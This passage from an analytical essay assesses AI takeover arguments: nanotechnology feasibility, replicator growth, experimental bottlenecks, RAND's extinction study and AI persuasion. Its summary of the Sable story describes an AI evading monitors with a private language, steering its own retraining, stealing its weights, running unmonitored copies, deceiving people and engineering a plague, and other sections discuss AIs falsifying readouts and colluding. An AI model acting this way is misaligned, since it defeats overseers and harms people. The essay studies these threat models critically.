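These results count heavily against Smalley's last objection. The tools only moved in and out along one direction, and with a suitable site or tool the intended reaction nearly always took place. The sticky-fingers problem appeared on bare silicon, but the researchers overcame it by preparing the site or changing the tool. Biostasis concludes that fat and sticky fingers were design problems in these limited systems, not fundamental barriers. Biostasis is not a neutral source, since cryonics organisations preserve people after death in the hope that future technology will repair them, but the data support its conclusion on this narrow point.

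The data give less support to designing everything by calculation. Blue and colleagues calculated that the carbon bonds slightly more strongly to the original tool (5.21 electronvolts) than to the silicon (5.18 electronvolts), which suggests it should tend to stay on the tool. In Cowie and colleagues' experiments, it nearly always ended up on the silicon. The calculated difference was too small to be a reliable guide, so the team had to find out by experiment where the carbon would go.

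The results themselves also call for caution. The microscope doesn't identify atoms directly, so the researchers inferred what they had made by comparing images with simulations and ruling out alternatives. For the four-carbon chain, the simulated image contained a detail that the real one lacked, which they attribute to limited resolution. A perfect score in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. Cowie and colleagues repeated each step of their sequence at least tens of times, and some steps more than a hundred times. But Biostasis still lists independent replication as an open question, and these papers had reported no outside replication by June 2026. The company has filed patents and wants to sell the technology, and it treats the data behind Blue and colleagues' paper as proprietary, though academics can ask for more.

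### From eighteen atoms to a replicator

The largest carbon pattern built so far has 18 atoms and no moving parts, while the bacterium-sized machine described earlier would have about 50 billion atoms. Each tool molecule can deliver only one carbon pair, so the researchers have to use a new one for each pair, and chemists make these molecules in advance by ordinary methods. The microscope, vacuum system and refrigeration equipment are all vastly larger than anything the researchers build with them. A replicator would have to make all its own equipment, or get it from a factory that could, and would also need energy, raw materials and a control system.

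Speed is another problem. Cowie and colleagues report yields but no placement rate in their main text. Each placement must be far slower than the two atoms a second assumed above, because the method takes a new image after every small step towards the surface. Many probes could work in parallel, and software could run them, but nobody has demonstrated either with this method.

Errors become more serious as structures grow. If each placement fails with probability e, and failures are independent, the chance of making n placements without any error is

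P = (1 − e)ⁿ

At the 93 per cent success rate for a first carbon pair, nine placements in a row would all succeed a little over half the time. A 3,500-atom gear would need 1,750 placements of two atoms each, and the chance of getting them all right would be about 1 in 10⁵². An even chance of a perfect gear would require a failure rate of about 1 in 2,500 per placement.

This calculation assumes that nobody can correct a mistake. But in one case, Blue and colleagues found a stray silicon atom on the surface and removed it with another tool, an early form of error correction. Some errors could also be harmless, as many are in living cells. However, an error deep inside a solid part would be much harder to reach than that loose atom.

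The low temperature may matter less than it seems. Silicon removal worked as well at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, as at 4 K, and a factory could make parts in the cold for use at room temperature. A need for cold would still be a problem for the replicators in the most alarming scenarios, which are supposed to copy themselves outdoors.

So the experiments have demonstrated one of Drexler's basic operations, for a few kinds of atom on one kind of surface. They don't show whether anyone could combine such operations into a replicator, or how long an AI would need to do it.

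### How fast could replicators multiply?

The argument often relies on how quickly a replicator could multiply once it existed. Start with a single machine of 10⁻¹⁵ kg and let the total mass double until it reaches 10¹⁵ kg, which is roughly the dry mass of all life on Earth. The number of doublings is

log₂(10¹⁵ / 10⁻¹⁵) = log₂(10³⁰) ≈ 100

This would take about four days at one doubling an hour, the rate the supplement takes from Drexler's work, and about 100 days at one doubling a day. The starting amount makes little difference, since beginning with a million machines would save only 20 doublings.

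Algae double about once a day in good conditions but haven't covered the planet, because they run out of light or nutrients and other organisms eat them. Iron, which most life needs in small amounts, often limits their growth. Some proposed replicators are meant to avoid that limit by using only carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which they could take from the air. But carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04 per cent of the air and contains about 9 × 10¹⁴ kg of carbon in total, less than a population of 10¹⁵ kg made mostly of carbon would need.

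Energy also limits how fast replicators could multiply. In a 2000 paper, Freitas assumed that they would use about 100 million joules to build each kilogram of new replicators. Making the last half of 10¹⁵ kg in an hour would take more than 100 times the power that Earth absorbs from the Sun, and making it in a day would take nearly five times that power. Even if the machines captured all of this sunlight and wasted none, they would need about ten days to collect enough energy for the full 10¹⁵ kg. They could get extra energy by burning living things, but they would then need more energy to turn the resulting carbon dioxide into building material.

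Freitas also considered how fast replicators could spread, how well ecosystems would resist them and how much heat they would give off. He estimated that replicators would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the planet by only about 4 °C. Faster ones would give off more heat, which would make them easier to notice. He concluded that careful monitoring could detect every case he examined early enough for people to respond.

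The supplement draws on the same paper for a much faster case, in which replicators living on sunlight and air black out the sky in less than three days and consume the biosphere. A footnote revises the calculation. Freitas had taken his figures as an upper limit on speed, but he had assumed that most of each machine's mass would be radiation shielding, because Drexler had assumed that a single radiation strike would disable a machine. Drexler was being cautious, since a design that worked under that assumption would surely work without it. But the same assumption makes an estimate of the greatest possible danger too low, because lighter machines could multiply faster.

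Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat Freitas's result as a middling estimate. They suggest that the true physical limit might be anywhere from three hours to thirty days, and is almost surely not three years. They don't derive this range, and three hours is less plausible than thirty days. A machine would have to copy itself in under two minutes to complete 100 doublings in three hours, about ten times as fast as the bacterium *E. coli* in a rich broth. Thirty days allows about seven hours per doubling, which is longer than the fastest algae need, although limited sunlight and carbon would still slow the last few doublings.

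These limits give much less protection against replicators that stop at a smaller total. Making a thousand tonnes of them would take only 70 doublings from the same starting point, or about three days at one doubling an hour. By Freitas's figure, this would take the energy a large power station produces in a little over a day. An AI that wanted its own factories could do a great deal with a thousand tonnes of programmable machinery, so the difficult step is building the first replicator.

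## Would physical plans take too long?

In Yudkowsky's best-known scenario, from the chapter he drafted in 2006, an AI running on a computer builds its first molecular machines in about a week. It learns to predict how proteins fold, designs some of its own, orders them from mail-order laboratories, and gets a person to mix them. The proteins assemble themselves into a crude machine that takes the AI's instructions and builds a better machine, and each new machine builds a better one until the AI has molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky added that this was only the plan he could think of. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would have about 19,000 years of thinking time in that week to find a better plan.

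His 2008 short story *That Alien Message* tells the same plan from the AI's side. Humanity lives in a computer simulation run by slow, rather dim aliens. People learn the aliens' physics, do "simulated engineering", send designs to alien laboratories and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix the vials. Three generations of machines follow. This takes the aliens three days and humanity half a billion years, so people think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. Getting internet access and learning how the network works takes only 35 alien minutes. Most of the remaining time presumably goes on laboratory work, deliveries and assembly, which thinking faster doesn't speed up.

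Nothing goes wrong in either version. Each protein behaves as the designer expected when combined with the others, and each machine builds a working successor on the first attempt. If every physical step took ten attempts, one after another, the three days would become a month, however quickly people thought.

### Trial and error by human hands

*Contra EY*, a June 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, objects to this. ("EY" is Yudkowsky.) It accepts that people sometimes build remarkable things very quickly. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made its first batch of COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But those teams had decades of earlier work to draw on, and nobody has built a factory out of proteins.

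The author thinks new kinds of technology are a better comparison. He or she counts 27 years from the start of the Wright brothers' work to the first mass-produced aeroplane, and 36 years from the first mRNA vaccines in a laboratory to the first in mass production. Until an AI has reliable machines of its own, it depends on people to run its experiments and keep it supplied. The author therefore expects it to need at least 30 years, no matter how clever it is.

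These intervals are a poor measure of how long the research has to take. They end with mass production, while an AI might need only one working machine. They also include long stretches when few people were trying. The post counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but nobody could have started designing the bomb before the discovery of nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and it was ready less than seven years later. The Wright brothers took four years to build a prototype that flew. These cases suggest more like four to seven years for a determined effort. That is much less than 30 years, but even four years is about 200 times as long as a week.

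The post also argues that research gets harder as it advances. It cites an estimate that by the late 2010s, keeping chips improving at a constant rate took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. I would worry about that figure if research effort were going to stay scarce, but everyone in this dispute grants that there would be a supply of fast AI researchers.

Factories are a harder problem. A comment quoted in the post points out that no factory on Earth runs entirely without people, and that even highly automated ones make a fixed set of products. Switching to a new product means physically changing the machines. Making a complex chip from raw material takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks, even with all the equipment in place. An AI could perhaps design a faster production line, but someone would have to build it.

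*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* argues that an AI would have to learn from experiments before it could design working nanomachines. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every chip on it and published how it behaves. Nanomachine parts have no such documentation. To produce it, an AI would need good laboratories to run well-specified experiments, build prototypes and report in detail how they failed. The author thinks people could delay this step by years if the AI's operators wanted to and the rest of the world cooperated a little.

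### What could an AI calculate instead?

An AI could skip an experiment if it could work out the result beforehand. Physicists know the laws that govern atoms extremely well, but they can solve the equations exactly only for very small systems. For n particles that can each be in two states, a full quantum description generally takes

2ⁿ numbers

Describing the quantum state of fifty particles takes about 10¹⁵ numbers, and for three hundred particles it takes about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even a small protein has thousands of electrons.

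Chemists get round this with approximations. A commenter on the nanobot post mentions density functional theory, which works with the overall density of the electrons instead of all their possible joint arrangements. In its standard form, doubling the size of the system takes about eight times as much computing, whereas doubling n in the formula above squares the work. This makes many useful calculations possible, but it introduces errors, and small errors in energy can have large effects. The relative likelihood of two outcomes in equilibrium depends on

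exp(ΔE / k_B T)

where ΔE is the difference in energy between them. At room temperature k_B T is about 0.026 electronvolts, so an error of 0.1 electronvolts changes the predicted ratio by a factor of nearly 50. The calculated difference that proved such a poor guide in the silicon experiments was only 0.03 electronvolts.

Simulating motion also takes a lot of computation. A simulation that follows individual atoms usually advances about a millionth of a billionth of a second at a time. At 200 steps a second, each step of the cargo-hauling protein kinesin lasts five thousandths of a second, so simulating one would take around five trillion of these advances. Researchers can save time by treating groups of atoms as single units, but this makes the simulation less accurate.

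But an AI wouldn't need to simulate a whole factory atom by atom. As the same commenter says, engineers model one transistor in detail and then treat it as a simple component when they design a circuit. An AI could also choose predictable parts and leave generous safety margins. Another commenter quotes Drexler's observation that engineers built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. Drexler's comments on materials in the same passage give less support to the one-week scenario. He writes that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel. Engineers look it up or pull a sample in a machine until it breaks.

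Protein folding is the best evidence that such doubts can be mistaken. In a reply to the nanobot post, a writer who is apparently Yudkowsky recalls people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence probably couldn't predict how proteins fold. He had claimed only that it could do so for specially chosen proteins. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system far short of superintelligence, later did so for natural proteins in general. Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) notes that anyone with a computer can now estimate a protein's shape. The writer argues that the reasoning in the nanobot post would have ruled out AlphaFold.

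AlphaFold shows how much a computer can get from existing measurements, but it learned from a huge collection of protein shapes that people had worked out by experiment over decades. No comparable collection exists for machines that nobody has made. Knowing a protein's shape is also only part of knowing what it will do. *Contra EY* argued in 2022 that AlphaFold 2 gave a single stable shape for proteins that move, and couldn't handle the metals and other molecules that attach to them. Later versions have fixed much of the second problem. Designing a set of proteins that builds something never built before is still a much bigger job than predicting a protein's shape.

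Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that biologists lack the high-quality data a superintelligence would need, and that many of biology's present bottlenecks are "biophysical, rather than computational". It was written in response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### How far does existing data go?

Yudkowsky thinks people badly underestimate what a better mind could learn from the same observations. In *That Alien Message* he claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that there is a limit. One bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, so singling out one of N equally likely hypotheses takes at least

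log₂ N bits

Picking out one of a thousand hypotheses takes about ten bits of information, and a short video contains millions. So a lack of raw data wouldn't hold an AI back.

He also grants that data carry no information about a quantity they don't correlate with. The apple might help an AI choose between laws of gravity, but the AI already has the laws it needs to design a nanomachine. It lacks enough computing power to derive their consequences, or a measurement that would make the derivation unnecessary. One commenter on the nanobot post sees a vicious circle here, because an AI that had just escaped onto the internet would have limited computing power and might need nanotechnology to get more.

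The story also contains some evidence against its moral. Its people are much cleverer than we are and have ten years to study each picture the aliens send, yet they still have two leading theories after the first picture. The second picture refutes one theory, and the third forces a major revision of the other. A superintelligence would probably do far better, as Yudkowsky would say, but in the story new pictures corrected mistakes that ten years of thought hadn't.

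### The bottleneck

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes part of the objection. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* compares research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car that is ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, not 18, because the hour in the shop stays the same. In general,

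total time = thinking time / s + waiting time / w

where s is how many times faster the thinking gets and w is how many times shorter the waiting gets. Computer scientists know a version of this as Amdahl's law.

A hypothetical ten-year project might be 60 per cent thinking and 40 per cent waiting for physical results. If thinking became 10,000 times faster, the six years of thinking would shrink to about five hours, but the project would still take four years. Speeding up the thinking further would save at most those five hours. To finish in a month, the AI would have to cut the waiting time by a factor of about 48, and to finish in a week, by a factor of about 215.

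A 48-fold cut in waiting time looks more achievable when split into two smaller cuts. Waiting time is the number of rounds of experiment that must follow one another, multiplied by the length of each. If the four years consist of 48 month-long rounds, the AI could finish within a month by running four week-long rounds instead, which is a twelfth as many rounds, each a little under a quarter as long.

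The supplement suggests ways an AI might run fewer experiments and get results sooner. It might find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with a quick one, or build equipment that runs experiments faster. It might combine several experiments into one, even if a person couldn't interpret the results. It might run many cheap, unreliable tests at the same time. Or it might build a device that works if any of its ten best guesses is right.

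Running experiments in parallel can help enormously. Suppose each design has a 10 per cent chance of working. Someone who tests one at a time will need ten rounds on average. Someone who tests 50 at once has a chance of

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

that at least one works in the first round. Over three generations of machines, that is the difference between about 30 rounds and about three. Unreliable tests work in a similar way. If a test gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, the majority verdict of 25 such tests is right about 98 per cent of the time.

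Both sums assume that the errors are independent. If all 50 designs rely on the same wrong belief about how a surface behaves, all 50 will fail. A device built for ten possibilities won't help if none of them is true. Some rounds also have to happen in sequence, because nobody can test the second-generation machine until the first generation has built it. How much time the AI could save depends on how good its list of possibilities is, which is hard to know in a field where so few people have done experiments.

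An automated laboratory would shorten each round of experiments by removing the waits overnight, for deliveries and for busy technicians, but it wouldn't make cells grow faster. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes needs 30 doublings, or ten hours, to become a billion bacteria. If growth were the only delay, such a laboratory could fit about 70 rounds into a month. That would be plenty for some projects, so an argument that relies on biology being slow gets weaker as laboratories become more automated. Projects that need slower-growing cells, or machines that have to be built first, would get far fewer rounds.

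Present-day AI systems do use trial and error when it is quick and easy. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, which worked entirely in software, tried one training method after another, but they may not have needed so many attempts. Software engineers also experiment constantly because a failed attempt hardly matters, and a system that had to wait a month for each result would presumably reason more carefully before each attempt.

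### Relativity, genomes and space probes

The supplement's main historical example is general relativity. By its account, eight years passed before astronomers tested the theory on new data, during the solar eclipse of 1919, and the wait didn't delay any real progress. The theory already explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, so a careful thinker could have accepted it without the eclipse.

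The eight years fit only if they start in 1911, when Einstein published an early prediction of how far the Sun bends starlight. That prediction was half the correct value. He reached the correct value in November 1915, when he finished the theory, less than four years before the eclipse. He did this by reasoning, which supports the supplement. But the Mercury evidence came from generations of astronomers measuring the planet's position, so he had more than a few stray observations to work from. General relativity is also an unusually compact theory, whereas a nanofactory would depend on thousands of facts about how particular materials behave, which can't be derived from an elegant equation.

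The supplement has a better example in the GPS navigation system, whose builders it describes as allowing for two kinds of clock, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. On a test satellite launched in 1977, engineers included a relativistic correction that they could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about three weeks, measured the clock's drift, found it close to Einstein's prediction and switched the correction on. They didn't have to settle the question before launch, but they had only two possibilities to prepare for, and both were already written down.

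The supplement uses the Human Genome Project as an example of people noticing bottlenecks and removing them. It says the project finished two years early and $300 million below its $3 billion budget, and mapped most of the genome in its last two years with better methods. Finishing early cut the planned time by about 13 per cent, far short of the 48-fold speed-up required by the calculation above. Sequencing sped up much more after the project. Within two decades, machines could sequence a human genome in about a day, thousands of times faster than the original 13 years. So waiting can shrink by far more than the calculation requires, but engineers achieved this by building and testing several generations of sequencing machines, which was itself a long series of experiments.

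Space probes show that people can get complicated machines right without practising on the real thing. Repairs are nearly impossible, so engineers shake, heat and freeze the hardware for months before launch, use parts with a known history, and include general-purpose instruments that they can control from Earth. Even then, things go wrong that they didn't foresee. When the Galileo probe was on its way to Jupiter in 1991, its main antenna failed to open fully, probably because lubricant had worn off during journeys by truck. Engineers rescued much of the mission by compressing the data and sending them through a slower antenna. The supplement could fairly cite the rescue as an example of intelligence making up for a failed part, but it is harder to see how anyone could have deduced from first principles that the antenna would stick.

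### Has anyone worked out how long it would take?

The estimates so far range from a week to more than 30 years, and none of them comes from working through the steps of a specific project. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that this omission is normal. It quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch thinks it plausible that AIs could become that capable quickly, but says people have thought hard about how capable the AIs might be and very little about how difficult the technologies are to develop.

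Epoch wants researchers to choose one technology, state how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and then estimate how long development would take. It answers the complaint that nobody can predict a superintelligence by suggesting that researchers start with weaker AIs. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. (The reverse doesn't follow. If expert-level AIs would need 30 years, a superintelligence might still find a shorter way.)

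Engineers have sometimes done this kind of analysis well. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch admits that it chose successful examples and that the record might look much worse if all the failed predictions were counted. Tsiolkovsky also showed that spaceflight was possible without saying how long it would take to achieve, and premise 5 depends on how long things take.

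Epoch AI could think of only one public example that makes explicit assumptions about AI, Damon Binder's work on solar power. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* asks how quickly a solar industry with abundant robot labour could double in size. The starting point is the energy payback time, which is how long a system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day pays for itself in ten days. If the industry puts all its energy into growth, it can grow no faster than one over the payback time, so

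shortest doubling time = ln 2 × payback time ≈ 0.69 × payback time

or about a week for that panel.

Present-day solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designs panels that last one year and use as little material as possible. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the time needed to recover that energy falls to about ten days. Once he includes the energy and time needed to build the factories, the shortest doubling time is about 16 days. Across his four designs, the doubling time stays between roughly ten days and a month, even with long transport delays. At 16 days per doubling, an industry that started with one gigawatt would pass 18,000 gigawatts, roughly the world's present power use, in about seven and a half months.

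Binder carefully estimates how fast an industry could grow once it had the technology, but not how long the AI would take to develop it. He allows for decades of engineering advances and assumes that the robots already exist. He leaves out atomically precise manufacturing and says that chips and robots may be harder to multiply than solar panels. So even the one example Epoch found doesn't settle the dispute about trial and error.

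Estimates based on existing technology are slower. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses standard data on American industry and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a sequence in which AIs first direct human workers, then run robot factories, and eventually use nanotechnology. It expects this industrial growth to start after the rapid growth in AI ability and to be slower. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that doubling would take about a year with present machinery and plentiful AI thinking, at which rate a thousandfold increase would take about ten years.

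The same work suggests that human labour might not be as slow as *Contra EY* assumes. It estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over the manual work, by making workers about twice as productive, organisations three times as well run and the manual workforce twice as large. People following good instructions around the clock might get through a research programme much faster than the Wright brothers did. But they would have to be willing, and an AI hiding its purpose couldn't simply ask for everything it needed.

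Building a first replicator could plausibly take anywhere from several months to several years, and the evidence doesn't narrow that range much further. A week looks much too short unless nearly every design works on the first try, and thirty years looks too long if many people and well-equipped laboratories are helping.

A slow plan could still succeed. *Contra EY* expects the AI to spend decades persuading people to let it run complicated experiments and manage their supply chains, supposedly to improve their lives, and then to kill them when it no longer needs them. The nanobot post is more hopeful about the early stages. It argues that experiments which teach an AI how to build nanomachines have to involve nanomachines, so the AI couldn't get the data from unrelated work that looked harmless.

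## Could it cause a catastrophe without nanotechnology?

In the takeover story that makes up Part II of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI has nearly won before it invents any nanotechnology. The AI, Sable, is made by a fictional company called Galvanic. For about three years, Sable relies on computers, money, robots, a virus and people who don't know whom they are working for. Molecular machines appear only in the story's last chapter. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe that chapter's technologies as their best guesses about what physics allows, and say it "doesn't actually matter" how close to the physical limits a superintelligence gets. Proving diamond replicators impossible would therefore refute the story's ending but not the takeover.

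### How Sable takes over

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the plot. Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable begins to reason in a new internal language that the company's monitors can't follow, and realises it could achieve more without its restrictions. It has no internet access, but it expects Galvanic to train future versions to think in whatever way solved the problems. It therefore repeats certain thoughts while solving them, so that training will reinforce those thoughts too. This works, and Galvanic releases the retrained model to corporate customers.

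Copies of Sable on the customers' networks start coordinating. They steal Sable's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run an unmonitored copy on 2,000 chips. Sable also secretly replaces Galvanic's next product, Sable-mini, with its own design. Over the next two months it earns and steals money, befriends isolated people, works remotely under false identities, and has a human helper put robots in a barn.

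Three months later, Sable is mainly worried about rival AIs, some of them in military laboratories that it can't reach. It designs a cancer-causing virus, which spreads around the world from a laboratory. Sable-mini can design a treatment for each patient, so people run it on every suitable chip they have. A tenth of the world's population dies within six months, and robots begin to take over the dead workers' jobs. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable finally understands its own workings well enough to improve itself safely. It becomes a superintelligence, develops nanotechnology in about a week and goes on to boil the oceans.

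Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II* that the Sable scenario isn't a prediction. They accept that a story made of plausible choices soon becomes very unlikely as a whole, but they think the outcome is easier to predict than the path because many paths lead to it. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they deliberately chose a slow scenario that readers could follow, though Sable could have become a superintelligence at the start.

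The argument from many paths is stronger if the plans fail independently. A plan with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely to succeed, has about an 11 per cent chance of succeeding. With 20 such plans that fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 90 per cent. But if every plan begins with the same step, and that step has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance that any plan succeeds can't exceed 50 per cent, however many there are. A failed plan might also alert people to the others.

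The obstacles that matter most are those that many plans share. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that Sable would have struggled if Galvanic had taken Sable's new internal language as a warning or had protected its weights better. He also finds it implausible that a plague could last for years without anyone suspecting an AI. On the companion website, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* replies that an AI shut out of the world's laboratories would find another way, perhaps by founding a religion or buying robots to build its own laboratory. That is a reasonable answer about laboratories, which are only one way to do harm. It is less convincing about the theft of the weights, because Sable's later plans depend on having a copy that nobody is watching.

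### Could it kill everyone?

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tried to refute this by examining three ways an AI might cause extinction, and asked only whether it could succeed, not whether it would try.

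Vermeer and his colleagues found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, the warheads couldn't hit everyone or contaminate all the world's farmland, and they would raise less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The war would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but Vermeer expects that some people would survive and might rebuild.

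Pandemics worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. Vermeer thinks a combination of diseases could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them. According to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team couldn't determine whether pandemics were a likely extinction risk and couldn't rule them out.

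The third method was deliberately heating the planet. Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and Vermeer says a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave nowhere habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, although they couldn't say how an AI would help cause it. People make more plastic than that every year, so industry could produce that much gas, but an AI would have trouble hiding the production.

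RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped

The first requirement seems to rule out an indifferent AI, which has no wish to kill anyone. RAND's researchers say that none of their three scenarios could plausibly end in extinction unless someone intended it. But an indifferent AI could come to intend extinction as a means to something else, such as stopping people from building a rival. Once in charge, it might also cause extinction without intending to. The researchers say nobody could heat the planet that much by accident, partly because the work would have to be hidden from human observers. But an AI that already ran the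 world's industry would not need to hide the work, and the waste heat from its machines could kill people even if the AI never meant to.

### Could it take control without killing everyone?

Permanent loss of control also counts as a catastrophe, and RAND's study wasn't designed to assess it. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, made this its main criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argues that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the population. Once an AI had taken control, it could kill people by any method and at any speed, or leave them alive.

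The general point is right, but the Dutch example understates what conquest requires. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion by a much stronger army, which could occupy the country afterwards. An AI would need a comparable force, or people who obeyed it. One commenter also complained that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately chosen to study extinction. That is a fair defence of RAND, but not of anyone who cites the study as evidence against catastrophe in the wider sense.

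An AI might not need a weapon if people voluntarily gave it control. Companies could let AI systems run factories, supply chains and investments because the systems did it better, and armed forces could hand over control because their rivals had. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes a fully automated economy that people could no longer understand without AI help. The AI could then falsify what human experts saw on their screens. The title refers to Stuxnet, malware that sent false readings to technicians at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant.

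Such an AI could also operate openly. If machines run by AI were profitable, people would buy them and help to build more. Suppose the AI-run part of the economy starts at 1 per cent of the total and doubles every year, roughly the rate Binder estimated for a fully automated economy, while the rest grows by 3 per cent a year. The AI-run part would overtake the rest in about seven years. The AI could then outbid people for land, security services and political influence without breaking any laws.

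A company that delegates the running of its warehouses to an AI is still in control if it can replace the AI next month. People lose control when they can no longer take the decisions back, perhaps because nobody remembers how to do the work or because the AI would stop them. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND asks how people would notice that they were losing their ability to shape the future in this way. This kind of loss would be slow, but it could be hard to detect because there might never be an obvious day on which it happened.

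It isn't inevitable either. Many different AIs would probably be running this economy, and Kraus suggests that billions of capable AI agents might stop any one of them from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that the agents could coordinate and leave people out. Kraus answers that aligning AIs may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and needn't be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. An economy run by AIs that mostly care about people would be very different from one run by indifferent AIs, so this part of the dispute depends on premise 1.

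Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even human-level AIs could win if there were enough of them. It compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Those people would be dangerous, but they would have their own planet to live on, whereas AIs need people to look after their computers.

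### Who would repair the power lines?

An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon lose its electricity, because people run the power stations and repair the grid. People also make the chips and replace broken parts in data centres. RAND's researchers expected that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down. An essay in the newsletter Understanding AI made the same point, noting that few if any robots had the dexterity to fix overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables.

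Some people reply that the AI could survive on a small scale. A chip can last for years, and solar panels could power it after the grid failed. With one working computer and a robot that could build other robots, the AI might scavenge parts and slowly rebuild. But the robots would have to make or find every part they needed. If each robot needs a special bearing that the AI can't make, and there are 500 in storage, it can build only 500 more robots, even if it can make everything else. Modern machines contain parts from many specialised factories, so this could be a serious problem for an AI that acted too early.

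*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* concludes that the AI would first need an industry of its own. According to the post, this robotic infrastructure would have to grow to about the size of the whole world economy and include secret data centres that could survive retaliation, though hiding all this could be difficult. An AI probably wouldn't need that much just to keep its own machines running, but it would need far more than a single building full of robots.

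Building that industry could make the execution time much longer. An AI that needs 100 million capable robots and starts with 100,000 would need a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. If the number of robots doubled every year, as *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates it could, this would take about ten years. At the recent rate of one doubling every six years, it would take about sixty.

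However, people may build the robots for their own reasons. The AI wouldn't have to spend time building any robots that companies had already built when it started its plan. If an AI became dangerous in a world that already had 50 million robots able to do repair work, it would need to double their number only once. So the AI's dependence on people protects them much better now than it would after a long period of ordinary automation.

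Sable deals with the problem by keeping enough people alive to maintain its infrastructure until robots can replace them. It looks for a virus that will let it choose whom to save, which also makes people depend on it. They could in principle shut down every copy of Sable-mini, but their sick relatives would then lose their treatment. In terms of the inequality, the plan takes longer, but people also take longer to decide to stop the AI, even if they begin to suspect it.

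An AI's dependence on human workers is therefore a strong objection to the claim that it would cause sudden extinction, but a weaker objection to the claim that people would lose control of it. Workers who maintain its power supply have leverage only if they know there is a conflict and can agree to stop working. If they think they are doing an ordinary job, the AI can rely on them for as long as it needs to.

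### Could it get people to help?

An AI without robots would have to work through people, by paying, persuading or deceiving them. There is now good evidence that AI can be persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had time to prepare and could earn large bonuses, but the AI was more persuasive. They returned for a second experiment after about eight hours of practice with a coaching tool built around the same AI.

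| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
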